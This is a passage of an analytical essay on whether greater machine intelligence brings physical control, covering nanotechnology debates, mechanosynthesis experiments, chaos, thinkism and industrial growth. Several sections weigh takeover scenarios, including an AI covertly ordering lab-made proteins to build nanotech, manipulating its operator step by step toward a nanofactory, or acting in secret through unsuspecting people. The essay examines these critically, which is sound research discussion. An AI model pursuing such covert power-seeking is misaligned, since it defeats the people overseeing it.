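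Using the tape twice avoids an infinite regress, since a description that had to contain a complete description of itself would never end. Cells similarly read DNA to make proteins and copy it before dividing. Von Neumann worked out the scheme before anyone knew the structure of DNA.

His proof was mathematical, however, and set the machine in an imaginary grid of squares, where parts never wear out and material never runs short. According to *Origins of Life* (2017), it is an open problem whether a true universal constructor can exist in the physical world. The paper describes technological civilisation as an approximation to one, because it can do things that otherwise seem impossible, such as producing quantities of technetium, an element almost absent from nature. According to *Tests of constructor theory* (2026), a proof that simpler constructors could build a universal one should exist,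 but the paper does not supply it. The paper adds that the machine would have to be macroscopic and would need power, maintenance and materials from outside. Even a universal constructor would therefore depend on supplies that somebody could cut off.

### From Feynman's lecture to the nanofactory

The engineering version of the argument began with *There's Plenty of Room at the Bottom*, a lecture the physicist Richard Feynman gave at Caltech in December 1959. In *The Drexler-Smalley debate on molecular assembly*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil quotes the lecture's central claim, that the principles of physics "do not speak against the possibility of maneuvering things atom by atom". Feynman suggested reaching that scale in stages, in which remote-controlled hands would build hands a quarter of their size, which would build still smaller ones.

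The engineer K. Eric Drexler developed the suggestion into a programme. His popular book *Engines of Creation* (1986) described assemblers, devices that would hold reactive molecules in position so that they joined where the designer wanted. In ordinary chemistry, molecules meet largely through random motion in a liquid or gas. An assembler could control which molecules met by moving them mechanically, and could keep the others apart. Chemists call this mechanosynthesis.

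Drexler could point to every living cell as evidence that physics permits programmed molecular assembly. The ribosome reads a strand of RNA three letters at a time and, for each triplet, adds one of about 20 kinds of amino acid to a growing chain. Different RNA produces a different protein, which is why Deutsch treats the ribosome as part of a programmable constructor. However, ribosomes make only chains, which then fold in water through thermal motion. They are proof that a machine can assemble proteins from a code, but much weaker evidence that one could assemble a laptop.

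In *Nanosystems* (1992), a technical book based on his doctoral thesis, Drexler designed a desktop system that would work more like a factory than a cell. Computers would direct tiny arms and conveyors to join molecules into small parts, and larger arms would join those into bigger ones. This "nanofactory" could make objects of everyday size, including more nanofactories.

The expected productivity comes from a scaling rule. An arm of length *L* whose tip moves at speed *v* can make roughly *v*/*L* movements per second. At one metre per second, a one-metre arm makes about one movement per second, and an arm a millionth of that length makes about a million. The small arm carries a far smaller load, but relative to its own weight it handles a million times as much per second. The rule is sound mechanics, but it doesn't show that anyone can build the arm or that the molecules it brings together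 will react as intended.

### Cheap designs and cheap objects

In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil combined this proposal with his claim that information technologies improve exponentially. He argued that molecular manufacturing would turn information and cheap raw materials into almost any product. Making things would then be a form of information processing, so manufacturing would improve exponentially too.

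The inference holds only for the part of the cost that consists of information. The cost of one object is roughly

*C* = *D*/*n* + *M* + *E* + *T*,

where *D* is the cost of the design, *n* the number of copies, *M* materials, *E* energy, and *T* the machine time, including repairs and testing. Suppose a chair costs £100 to make and £5 of that pays for its design. If AI makes design free, the chair costs £95. A better design might also save wood and machine time, but these savings would not continue at the pace of computing just because a computer had found them.

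Recorded music became almost free to copy once it was digital, but a song needs no new material, and listeners already owned the speakers. DNA is a closer comparison for manufacturing, because machines both read it into computers and write it from computer files. The cost of reading a human genome fell from around $100 million in 2001 to under $1,000 two decades later, a factor of more than 100,000. The price of writing a gene, the step that produces new matter, fell much less, by perhaps a few hundred times over a similar period.

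Computing improved so quickly partly because engineers could keep representing each bit with less material, and a smaller bit is just as useful. This does not carry over to objects such as chairs, which have to stay a certain size to work. While transistors became cheaper, the most advanced factories that make them came to cost well over $10 billion each.

Kurzweil's argument would be stronger if machines could build their own replacements, because *T* would then fall as well, at a rate that depends on how fast the machines reproduce. This stronger version depends on whether something like Drexler's nanofactory can work.

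### Fat fingers, sticky fingers and water

The best-known challenge to Drexler came from Richard Smalley, a chemist who had shared the 1996 Nobel Prize for discovering a new form of carbon. In his 2001 Scientific American article *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots*, Smalley wrote that Drexler's robots would "never" arrive.

Smalley first considered how long a single assembler would take. Twelve grams of carbon contain about 6 × 10^23 atoms, so an assembler placing a billion atoms a second would need about 19 million years to make that much. Assemblers would therefore have to copy themselves in enormous numbers. He then gave two reasons why they couldn't do the chemistry.

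His "fat fingers" objection was that a chemical bond depends on all the atoms around it, so an assembler would need a manipulator for each of those atoms to control a reaction. The manipulators would themselves be made of atoms, so they would not fit into a space about a nanometre (a billionth of a metre) across. His "sticky fingers" objection was that the atom being moved would often cling to the manipulator, so the assembler couldn't release it in the right place.

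Drexler and several colleagues replied the same year that many reactions involve only two reactants, so one can be fixed in place while a single tool carries the other. They conceded that stickiness would spoil some reactions but saw no reason to think it would spoil all. They argued that neither problem can be fundamental, since the ribosome has neither. They also pointed out that *Nanosystems* had assumed a million placements a second, not a billion, and that at Smalley's speed the machines would overheat and fall apart.

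*Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) introduces the letters in which the two men continued their debate in *Chemical & Engineering News*. Drexler complained that he had never proposed fingers that grip individual atoms. His machines would position whole molecules, whose atoms stay bonded to their neighbours and need no separate control.

Smalley replied that placing molecules would take even more fingers than placing atoms. He accepted that a tool like an enzyme or ribosome could do precise chemistry, but said that such tools work only in water, so they could never make anything unstable in water. He added that living things have never made steel or a silicon crystal. He asked Drexler to describe any method he had for doing enzyme-like chemistry without water, which chemists had been seeking for centuries.

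Drexler answered that nanofactories would contain no enzymes. He argued that holding the reactants in position would take the place of a solvent, prevent most unwanted reactions, and allow millions of steps a second with the reliability of a computer's switches. If a step gave the wrong product, engineers could change the conditions or choose another target. Smalley replied that pushing two molecules together usually produces some reaction, but seldom the desired one, and that the reactions that would work reliably were bound to make "a very, very short list".

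Smalley's claim that controlled synthesis requires water looks wrong. Chemists already knew that some enzymes work in organic solvents containing very little water, and chip-makers grow silicon crystals without any. Foresight Institute's *Drexler challenges opponents of nanotechnology* quotes a June 2004 letter in which Drexler said he had found no scientist willing to endorse the claim, but Drexler co-founded that institute, and silence from other scientists is weak evidence.

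The "short list" was a better objection because it was about how many reactions would work, which only experiments could establish. Drexler's confidence in digital reliability rested on calculation. A cell can build a ribosome, but that gives little information about whether a steel arm in a vacuum could build a transistor.

Soon afterwards, a US National Research Council committee reviewing the government's nanotechnology programme had to determine whether molecular self-assembly was technically feasible for manufacturing. It held a workshop of experts in February 2005 and published its findings in *A Matter of Size* (2006). The committee concluded that people could calculate what such systems might do in theory, but could not reliably predict the range of reactions, error rates, speed or efficiency they would achieve. It recommended funding researchers who could connect their models to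 experiments. Its findings supported neither Smalley's "never" nor any timetable.

### What laboratories can do now

The main tool for handling single atoms is the scanning tunnelling microscope, which moves a fine tip over a surface and measures the tiny current that crosses the gap. In a 1990 paper, researchers at IBM reported using one to arrange xenon atoms on nickel. But xenon atoms only rest on the surface, and building something solid requires strong bonds. Forming such bonds repeatedly is hard if nobody knows how the atoms at the end of the tip are arranged.

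Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues (2025), of the Ottawa company CBN Nano Technologies, solved this problem in *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication* by reversing the arrangement. They put tall molecules on a silicon surface and used a silicon probe with a flat end. Each molecule acts as a tip that images the probe, and the flat end of the probe becomes the building site. The molecules are also the building tools, because a voltage can knock off a protective iodine atom and expose a reactive end. The researchers line that end up with a target and set the voltage to zero, so any reaction comes from the mechanical movement as they bring the two surfaces together and pull them apart.

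The first demonstration removed single hydrogen atoms. Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026) then added carbon atoms in pairs, as reported in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*. In *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026) compared tools for adding carbon with tools for removing silicon.

| Operation | Intended result | Source |
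|---|---|---|
| Remove one hydrogen atom | 27 of 28 trials | Barrera and colleagues |
| Place a carbon pair on a prepared, hydrogen-coated site | 184 of 197 | Cowie and colleagues |
| Place a carbon pair on bare silicon | 107 of 197 | Blue and colleagues |
| Remove one silicon atom with a redesigned tool | 163 of 163 | Blue and colleagues |

Cowie and colleagues' largest pattern was an X made of nine carbon pairs (18 atoms). They also joined pairs into four-carbon chains, a structure nobody had previously reported on this surface. They worked at 4 kelvin (about −269°C). Everyone who wrote the three papers belongs to the company, so confirmation from another laboratory would add a good deal of confidence in the results.

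These results count against Smalley's claim that the difficulties were fundamental, because the reactions took place in a vacuum without water and one tool was enough to control them. But the sticky fingers problem did occur. On bare silicon, the tool often failed to release its carbon and tore a silicon atom out of the surface. Blue and colleagues exploited this by replacing one germanium atom in the tool with carbon, which strengthened its grip so much that it removed silicon every time. Cowie and colleagues needed the hydrogen coating to keep the surface intact so that they could place carbon reliably. Stickiness was an engineering problem, solved separately for each of these reactions. Smalley's list has begun to grow but is still short.

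Reliability is much further from Drexler's figures. Cowie and colleagues built an eight-carbon pattern in four steps that succeeded 93, 97, 92 and 84 per cent of the time. If the steps are independent and nobody corrects mistakes, the whole sequence works about 70 per cent of the time. At 97 per cent per step, a product with a thousand steps would come out right about once in 17 trillion attempts. Getting it right nine times out of ten would require an error rate of about one in 10,000 per step. The perfect record for removing silicon doesn't establish that errors are this rare, since even 100 successes in 100 trials are compatible with a true failure rate of about 4 per cent. Blue and colleagues did remove some stray silicon atoms afterwards, an early form of error correction, and large products probably can't be built without such correction.

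### What physics does forbid

Greater knowledge will not remove a few limits, but most of them are a long way from present technology.

The speed of light limits how far a controller can be from the machine it controls. A legged robot like those in the tests of language models needs 83 commands a second, or one about every 12 milliseconds. Light travels about 3,600 kilometres in that time, so a datacentre more than 1,800 kilometres away could not receive a reading and send back a command within one cycle, even with instant computation. A signal between Earth and Mars takes about 3 to 22 minutes each way. Control over long distances therefore requires some decisions to be made locally.

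Conservation of energy rules out more than perpetual motion machines. In Deutsch's formulation, no constructor can change the total energy of the things it works on, so if one of them gains energy, another must lose it. In the usual process for making aluminium, the chemistry alone requires about 6 kilowatt-hours per kilogram, and smelters use more than twice that. Better engineering could close part of the gap, but the process would still need the energy that the chemistry requires.

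Computation has a minimum cost as well, which the physicist Rolf Landauer derived in 1961. Erasing a bit turns two possible states into one. This lowers the entropy of the memory by *k* ln 2, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant, and the second law of thermodynamics requires the surroundings to gain at least as much. At temperature *T*, that means releasing heat of at least *kT* ln 2. At 300 kelvin, a warm room, the minimum is

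1.38 × 10^-23 × 300 × 0.693 ≈ 3 × 10^-21 joules.

Today's chips use many thousands of times more energy per switching operation than Landauer's limit. The limit applies only to erasing information, so a computer that never erased any could in principle use less.

Landauer's limit would not prevent atomically precise manufacturing either. A kilogram of carbon contains about 5 × 10^25 atoms. If a machine had to erase one bit for every atom it placed, it would need at least about 144,000 joules, enough to bring less than half a litre of water to the boil. A real machine would use far more energy, but, as Feynman said, the known limits leave a great deal of room for better machines.

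### From permitted to reachable

Physics also permits turning other metals into gold. In 1980 a team at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory that included Glenn Seaborg made a minute quantity from bismuth. Seaborg put the cost at more than a quadrillion dollars an ounce. Technetium is just as artificial, but nuclear reactors produce it as a by-product, and hospitals use it in millions of scans every year. Both transformations are achievable in Deutsch's sense, but only the technetium is of practical use, and no one could have predicted that from his dichotomy.

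Anyone who claims that somebody *will* be able to build something should be able to say who will build it, with what money, and by when. A company with specially made microscopes and molecules is currently working on mechanosynthesis, with money from the Canadian government and a banknote printer. More intelligence might speed up the work, but how much depends on how many experiments could be skipped. As for timing, 66 years passed between Feynman's lecture and the 18-atom X, and Kurzweil expected nanofactories in the 2020s.

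## Whether more intelligence brings more control

People who expect machine intelligence to achieve a great deal often begin by comparing humans with other animals. Chimpanzees are stronger than people, but people decide what happens to chimpanzees and their forests, and the usual explanation is that people are more intelligent. *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, describes intelligence as "the Human Superpower" and argues that large differences in cognitive ability go with large differences in the power to shape the environment. If so, a system as far above people in intelligence as people are above chimpanzees should gain far more control over matter than people have.

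The comparison supports a weaker claim. People 50,000 years ago had brains about as large as ours, but they had no metals, engines or vaccines. Their descendants gained those by finding things out, writing them down and building on them. François Chollet, the AI researcher to whom MIRI was replying, had already made this point. Crivello's *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants* quotes a summary in which Chollet holds that human intelligence is mostly external to the brain and that our environment is now the bottleneck. Even MIRI's example of a gap is partly about knowledge. People who don't know how temperature and pressure are related could not foresee what a device based on that relation would do until they learned the physics, which would not require a bigger brain.

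But chimpanzees have had as long as humans to build up knowledge and have accumulated very little. Intelligence seems to be what allows a species to build up knowledge at all, but the species' control over nature also depends on how much knowledge and equipment it has accumulated. The optimistic premise therefore holds only if a much better mind could skip most of this slow accumulation.

### How much a mind could learn from an apple

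The boldest version of that claim is in Yudkowsky's short story *That Alien Message* (2008). In the story, everyone on Earth is much cleverer than people are today, and the stars begin to flicker in a code that delivers one bit a second. After about seven weeks people have a picture of some four million bits, and they wait ten years for the next one. From a few such pictures they work out much of the physics of the senders' universe. Eventually they outwit the senders, who think far more slowly and never suspect anything.

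Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein came nowhere near using his evidence efficiently. He claims that a superintelligence connected to a webcam would be considering general relativity by the third frame of a falling apple, though perhaps not as its leading hypothesis.

Information theory limits how much can be inferred from evidence. One bit of evidence can be expected to eliminate at most half of the remaining probability, so *n* bits can single out one hypothesis from at most 2^*n* equally likely ones. Twenty bits would be enough for a million hypotheses, and one webcam frame contains millions of bits. Yudkowsky accepts that the limit exists, but thinks people wrongly assume it must be low.

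But most of those bits have nothing to do with gravity. A computational physicist who writes as titotal worked through the example. Two 100-gram apples half a metre apart attract each other with a force of a few trillionths of a newton, and a gentle breeze pushes each of them billions of times harder. Two apples falling side by side don't visibly approach each other, which seems to count against the idea that masses attract. To reach Newton's theory, the AI would have to assume that something about 25 orders of magnitude heavier than an apple was hidden off camera. Henry Cavendish needed a 160-kilogram ball and an apparatus built to keep out draughts to measure the attraction between objects in a laboratory.

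titotal had invited readers to study two pictures, one of an apple and one of grass, and then revealed that both were computer graphics. The programs that made them contained neither Newton's theory of gravity nor Einstein's, so no amount of thought could have found either theory there.

As worded, Yudkowsky's claim is only that the AI would consider general relativity, and a mathematically gifted mind might do that. But an engineer needs to know which theory is true, and someone has to find that out by making an observation for which the candidate theories predict different results. Even the people in the story learn a lot by reading the senders' physics papers, which report experiments the senders have already done. The people then order molecules that assemble into working nanomachines, and the story mentions no failed attempt.

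As titotal grants, a real AI system would start with far more than two pictures. It could probably have derived the known laws from the historical experiments much faster than people did. How much more it could discover depends on how much can be learned from existing data and how long it takes to collect more.

### Thinkism

In late 2008 Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, named the idea that intelligence alone can solve problems "thinkism". *Thinkism*, a post on his blog The Technium, quotes a scenario in which a new superhuman AI works out how to design proteins within hours, emails orders to laboratories that make them, and has the parts of a nanotechnological device two days later. Kelly thinks not much would happen the day after such an AI appeared. Nobody can discover how cells age by reading everything biologists have written, because biologists haven't yet done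 the necessary experiments, which can go no faster than the living cells they study. Physicists a thousand times cleverer than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. A simulated cell can run faster than a real one, but somebody still has to check the simulation against real cells.

*Think Twice* (2013), a response to Kelly, doubts this for two reasons. First, discoveries may need less evidence than people think, since some inventions came long after their ingredients. People had made lenses for more than two thousand years before anyone saw a cell through a microscope. Second, the pace of experiments may not be fixed. Researchers can run them faster, use less material, run many at once and choose more informative ones. One machine described in the response tested 1,536 compounds at a time, using 23 nanolitres of each.

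Some simple arithmetic helps here. If a project needs *k* rounds of experiments, each taking time *e*, with thinking time *t* before each round, then its total length is

*T* = *k*(*e* + *t*).

An infinitely fast thinker reduces the thinking time, *t*, to zero, but the project still takes *ke*, the time needed for experiments. Suppose researchers have 1,000 possible explanations, and each experiment takes a month and rules out half of those that remain. They need ten months if they run the experiments one after another. If they can run all ten at once, they need one month, and extra thinking can't shorten that.

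Kelly's objection is about *e*, which is weeks for many cell cultures and might be decades for a treatment meant to add twenty years to someone's life. The response is right that *k* can fall, because a good theory makes some experiments unnecessary. But its suggestion that a higher intelligence might need ten experiments where a lesser one needs a thousand is a guess, and researchers can run experiments in parallel only when the design of one doesn't depend on the result of another. The response also suggests that a superintelligence might work on a timescale of microseconds, but that would require accurate simulations of nearly everything, and much of the purpose of the experiments is to make such simulations possible.

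Kelly ends by telling readers they can relax, but this doesn't follow, because he also expects discovery to speed up significantly. A transformation that took ten years instead of a weekend could still be too fast for a legislature to keep up with.

Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, updates the objection for language models. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Reed argues that AI systems become good at what they can practise, and that most tasks have left no records to practise on. Programming is an exception, because programmers put a vast amount of their actual work on the internet as code. Most other jobs have left only writing about the work, which is why Claude can give fluent advice on the board game Dominion without being very good at it. An AI that improved itself inside a closed datacentre would therefore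 get better test scores without becoming much better at, say, designing drones for an actual war. It could learn to do such work only if people used it throughout the economy.

Reed admits that part of this is a guess. If he is right, people would have more warning, because the systems would have to learn where people could see them. But companies are already deploying AI as widely as they can, and each deployment that lets a system practice also gives it something to operate, such as a warehouse or someone's email account.

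### Amodei's five limits

Amodei accepts much of this objection. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, his 2024 essay about the benefits of AI, he rejects both the idea that superhuman AI would transform the world within days and the idea that it would add very little. He borrows the concept of marginal returns from economics. An air force that has run out of planes, for example, gains little by hiring more pilots. He lists five things that would similarly limit the gains from additional intelligence if it became plentiful.

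*The speed of the outside world* limits how fast anybody can learn from it. Experiments on animals can take months and experiments on people can take years, and scientists often can't design the next one until they have seen the results of the last.

Even clever people can't make progress without the relevant data. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them. Amodei suspects a superintelligence would do little better, except perhaps by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner.

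*Intrinsic complexity* makes some things unpredictable for everyone. Three stars orbiting one another can follow paths so sensitive to their starting positions that even an extremely powerful AI could forecast them only slightly further ahead than today's computers can.

*Constraints from humans* include laws, habits and the behaviour of governments. Supersonic flight and nuclear power both work, but Amodei thinks regulation or misplaced fear has greatly reduced their impact.

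Of the limits on the list, he treats only physical laws as absolute. Nothing can travel faster than light, for example, and stirring a pudding can't be undone.

The other limits may loosen with time. A smart enough biologist might find a way to learn from cells in a dish what now requires live animals, or might improve the clinical trial system. Amodei therefore expects these limits to severely restrict what intelligence can do at first, and to matter less as it finds ways around them. A commenter in *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, an online discussion of the essay, thinks even this is too cautious and doubts that anyone can be confident a bottleneck has no workaround. This doubt is reasonable, but it isn't evidence that a workaround exists.

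Constraints from humans slow only those who respect them, and Amodei assumes an AI system that does.

Amodei estimates that powerful AI could achieve 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years. He reasons that about one major discovery a year, usually a new technique, drives more than half of progress in biology, and that many more talented researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as often. His main example is CRISPR, a gene-editing method that scientists adapted from the immune system of bacteria. He writes that people had known about this system since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise they could repurpose it.

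That leaves out what happened in between. Researchers noticed the odd repeated sequences of DNA in 1987 without knowing what they did. In 2005 several groups matched pieces of them to the DNA of viruses, which was possible only because others had sequenced the viruses. An experiment in 2007 showed that the system protects bacteria, and by 2012 researchers could program a version of it to cut DNA where they chose. Better thinkers would probably have saved some of those 25 years, but for much of that time researchers lacked the data they needed. The tenfold estimate may still be right, but CRISPR supports it less well than he suggests.

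### The pinball argument

The argument from intrinsic complexity can be made mathematically. *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* (Heninger, 2023) describes an ideal table with three round disks, each with a radius *R* of 2 cm and at least *L* = 5 cm from the others. A ball bounces between the disks without friction. Its motion follows simple geometric rules, which the player knows perfectly.

Suppose that two possible paths of the ball run parallel, a tiny distance *db* apart, and meet a disk. Because the disk is curved, they strike it at slightly different angles. If θ is the angle of the collision, then *db* = *R* cos θ *d*θ, so the angles differ by *d*θ = *db*/(*R* cos θ). A ball leaves a disk at the same angle at which it arrived, which doubles the difference, and the two paths now diverge by 2*d*θ. Over the distance *L* to the next disk, they separate by at least

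2*L* *d*θ = (2*L*/*R*) × *db*/cos θ ≥ (2*L*/*R*) *db* = 5 *db*.

Each collision therefore multiplies the uncertainty by at least five. An atom is about 10^-10 metres across, and after 12 collisions an uncertainty of that size grows to 5^12 × 10^-10 metres, or 2.4 cm. This is more than the radius of a disk, so nobody can predict whether the ball will hit the next disk. Quantum mechanics rules out fixing the starting position much more precisely, because that would make the ball's velocity less certain.

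Better measurement helps very little. Someone who knew the position to within a millionth of a metre would lose track after about six collisions. Measuring it ten thousand times more precisely, to within the width of an atom, would extend this only to 12.

Systems in which small uncertainties grow exponentially like this are called chaotic. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, give the weather as another example, since detailed forecasts become worse than historical averages after about ten days. They argue that in such systems even unlimited intelligence soon reaches a limit on what it can predict. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) applies this to a story people sometimes tell about AI, in which a system says something that slightly changes its operator's tone in the next conversation, setting off a chain of events that ends in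 a nanofactory. No intelligence could plan such a chain, because an inherently unpredictable event would intervene somewhere along it.

The writer Gwern Branwen replied that Heninger had drawn a conclusion about skill from a calculation about a ball that nobody touches. Good pinball players catch the ball on a flipper, send it up a ramp that they know will return it, and catch it again, so they don't need to predict 12 bounces. Branwen says they can keep this up for days, until they are too tired. Heninger himself describes this strategy as a way to avoid the chaotic parts of the table.

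Feedback can make control much easier than prediction. If a player could see the ball after every bounce and nudge it back to within a tenth of a millimetre of the intended path, the error would grow to about half a millimetre before the next nudge. It would be no larger after a thousand bounces than after one. Branwen's engineering example is the tokamak, which confines extremely hot plasma with magnetic fields to fuse atomic nuclei. The plasma would escape almost at once without correction, but control systems that are fast rather than clever hold it in place. In 2025 a French tokamak held a plasma for 22 minutes. Branwen adds that someone who badly needed a high score could also open the machine or steer the ball with a magnet.

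Heninger's arithmetic is sound, and he is right that nobody can carry out a long, exact plan in a chaotic system without correcting it along the way. But he also claims that nobody can plan a consistently successful strategy without prediction. The players he describes are a counterexample, unless "prediction" means only looking one shot ahead.

Branwen's reply relies on feedback, however, which requires sensors, actuators and a fast connection between them wherever the control has to happen. Engineers surround the plasma in a tokamak with this equipment, and the plasma still sometimes escapes. Very little of the world has equipment like this. Other people might also notice each correction and oppose it. Chaos would therefore seriously hinder an AI system that had to work in secret through a chain of unsuspecting people, but it would hinder one that already ran the factories much less.

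*Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence*, another reply, points out that the argument from chaos could equally "prove" that humans can't make plans. What matters is how much regularity people have yet to discover. The reply sees no good reason to assume that little remains, but gives no reason to assume that a lot does.

### Diminishing returns

Chollet thinks that smart people are close to the limit of intelligence, though not quite at it individually. In posts from March 2026, quoted in the economist Noah Smith's newsletter Noahpinion, he calls intelligence "a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound", meaning that it measures how well a mind turns information into skill, and that no mind can exceed a perfect conversion. On this view, increasing intelligence is more like making a ball rounder than making a tower taller, because further polishing hardly changes a ball that is already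 nearly round. Machines will also be faster and have better memories, but he thinks people can get most of those advantages from their tools.

Whether this matters depends on how close human thinking already is to the best possible. Suppose a perfect mind extracts all the useful information from its evidence and a person extracts a fraction *h*. Better thinking about the same evidence can then extract at most 1/*h* times as much as the person does. If *h* is 0.8, a perfect mind extracts only 25 per cent more than we do, and if *h* is 0.001, it extracts a thousand times as much. Chollet evidently thinks that *h* is fairly high, while Yudkowsky thinks even Einstein fell enormously short of using evidence efficiently. Nobody has measured *h*, and it surely differs between tasks. AI Impacts illustrates this with games. Children learn to play noughts and crosses perfectly, so there is no room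 for improvement, whereas in chess the best machines have beaten the best people since 1997.

Those who expect little room for improvement elsewhere usually point to tasks that involve other people. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that much of the error in election forecasts comes from chance, and that trained people already forecast almost as well as possible. Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman cite Swedish data in which doctors, lawyers and economists scored higher on cognitive tests than mayors, members of parliament and chief executives. They infer that intelligence helps most in work with short horizons, where detailed prediction is possible. AI Impacts replies that chief executives may also need other qualities, such as charisma, and doubts that people with narrow AI tools could compete with a superintelligence.

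A common answer to Chollet is that returns diminish, but only far above the human level. A commenter in *Why do people think intelligence will be easy* observes that evolution had to fit the human brain through the birth canal and feed it on a limited number of calories. Neither restriction applies to a datacentre. Human brains are therefore unlikely to be the best possible, but this doesn't show how much control over the world a better brain would bring.

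Smith offers three other answers that would hold even if Chollet were right. The first is copying. People can get more work done by building more datacentres and robots, even if no single machine is cleverer than a person.

The second is what he calls distributed tacit knowledge. The German company Zeiss makes mirrors so smooth that if one were the size of Germany, its highest bump would be a millimetre. According to Smith, nobody at Zeiss could write down how to make them, because the process depends on many small tricks spread among many employees. An AI connected to sensors throughout a factory might find and combine such tricks quickly. But the owners would have to install the sensors and let it experiment on the production line, and the glass would still take just as long to cool.

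Smith's third answer is that nature may contain "cloud laws", regularities too complicated for a person to state but reliable enough for a machine to use. His example is language, which language models produce well even though linguists never found simple rules for it. He hopes plasmas, turbulence or economies might turn out to be similar. This is speculation, but if he is right about even one of them, machines could gain control over something people have never understood.

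None of this has yet transformed daily life. Smith reported in mid-2026 that an AI model had just disproved the Jacobian conjecture, an 87-year-old problem in mathematics, but that productivity growth was unremarkable. Chollet's bound would explain the contrast, but so would slow experiments, slow institutions or the short time since such models appeared. The contrast is at least consistent with the idea that intelligence produces results first where no experiment is needed, since a mathematician can check a counterexample by calculation alone.

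### The comparison with magic

The political scientist Henry Farrell compares Amodei's hopes with Renaissance magic. In his newsletter, Programmable Mutter, he describes Cornelius Agrippa, a magus and engineer who believed that mathematics and magic were inseparable, and that a master of both could make statues that moved and spoke. Farrell thinks Amodei makes a similar mistake in expecting a large enough language model to become truly intelligent, because such models only imitate thought, as the statues only imitated life.

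Farrell therefore objects mainly to the idea that companies can build a country of geniuses by enlarging today's models, and only secondarily to claims about what the geniuses could do. He wrote soon after Amodei's essay appeared. Results like the one in mathematics have since weakened his objection because, whatever the model was doing, it found something that mathematicians had missed for 87 years.

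Another part of his comparison holds up better. The Renaissance automata remained curiosities, but their clockwork and hydraulic mechanisms were forerunners of the steam engines and geared machines that later drained mines and drove factories. Those mechanisms gave their makers power over nature, and knowing the right symbols contributed nothing. Amodei has himself written that intelligence "isn't magic fairy dust", so he would agree with this much.

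### What has happened in biology

The best evidence that computation can replace experiments comes from predicting the shapes of proteins. What a protein does depends largely on the shape its chain of amino acids folds into, and finding one shape by experiment can take months or years. In 2020 AlphaFold 2, a program from Google's AI company DeepMind, predicted many shapes about as accurately as laboratories could measure them. In 2022 DeepMind published predictions for more than 200 million proteins.

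AlphaFold had learned from roughly 170,000 structures that experimenters had measured over about half a century, and it eventually predicted more than a thousand times as many. This partly supports Kelly, because the data came first and took decades to collect. But he had quoted the idea of an AI solving protein folding in a few hours as an example of thinkism, and a computer can now predict the shape of a typical protein in less time than that, using a program that isn't even a general intelligence. AlphaFold also looks like a good example of one of Smith's cloud laws, since nobody had managed to write down a simple rule for predicting a protein's shape from its chain of amino acids.

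Few other questions in biology have 170,000 measured answers to learn from. A doctor also can't tell from a predicted shape whether a drug will work or what else it will do in the body. Amodei expects AI to do more than analyze data. He imagines a "virtual biologist" that designs experiments and directs robots or people to carry them out. GPT-5 has already done some of this in an automated laboratory, though people still loaded the machines.

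One fear is that advice from AI could let an untrained person carry out a biological attack. In February 2026 Hong and colleagues reported a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted a series of laboratory tasks, some with help from AI models and some with only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2 per cent completed the core tasks, which was the trial's main measure, compared with 6.6 per cent of the internet-only group.

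Those percentages amount to about four people in one group and five in the other. With so few successes, AI could have more than doubled the chance of success or cut it by more than half. Most people in both groups failed, which suggests that these novices mainly lacked something other than access to good advice, perhaps manual skill or the ability to see what had gone wrong. The trial used models from mid-2025, and much stronger ones have appeared since, apparently without a comparable trial. It also does not show what a trained biologist could do with the same help.

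Even when an AI system contributes to a discovery, it can be hard to separate its contribution from that of the people who supplied its data. Suppose a company announced that its model had helped discover a new enzyme, and a research group replied that it had studied the enzyme for years and had given its findings to the model. If the group was right, it had already done the slow part of the work in its laboratory. The model might still have identified something in the findings that the researchers had missed. To find out, someone would have to compare what the group knew before it consulted the model with what the model added, then test whether the addition was correct.

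## How fast machines could take over physical production

A country can't manufacture workers as it does machines, so the number of workers limits physical production. Once every factory worker has good equipment, another machine adds little because nobody is free to run it. If machines could also do the workers' jobs, this limit would disappear. Machines would build more machines, which would build still more, and physical production would grow at an accelerating rate. Writers call this an industrial explosion, by analogy with the feedback loop in which AI systems build better AI systems.

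### From one product to four hundred industries

Suppose an economy makes a single product, a general-purpose machine that can build copies of itself. Each year the stock of machines produces new machines worth half its own value, and 5 per cent of the stock wears out. If people reinvest a share *s* of the output, the stock grows at the rate

*g* = 0.5*s* − 0.05.

Reinvesting all output would make the stock of machines grow by 45 per cent a year. If growth is continuous, the stock doubles in ln 2/0.45, or about 1.5 years. Reinvesting only a fifth of output would lower growth to 5 per cent a year, and doubling would take about 14 years.

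The numbers are invented, but the slow case resembles a rich country today. Binder (2026) points out in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. Reinvesting much more would achieve little while people still have to run the machines. In this example, automation speeds up growth by making it worthwhile to reinvest nearly everything, even if no machine works any better.

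Real economies make many products and need them in the right proportions. In a simple example, nothing wears out, and each machine can spend a year making either a tonne of steel or, from a tonne of steel, one new machine. If half the machines make steel and half make machines, the number of machines grows by 50 per cent a year. If nine-tenths make steel, growth drops to 10 per cent and unused steel piles up.

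John von Neumann, who designed the self-copying machine with a tape, also worked out the general version of this problem. His method uses what each industry needs to calculate the fastest rate at which all industries can grow together, and the proportions this requires.

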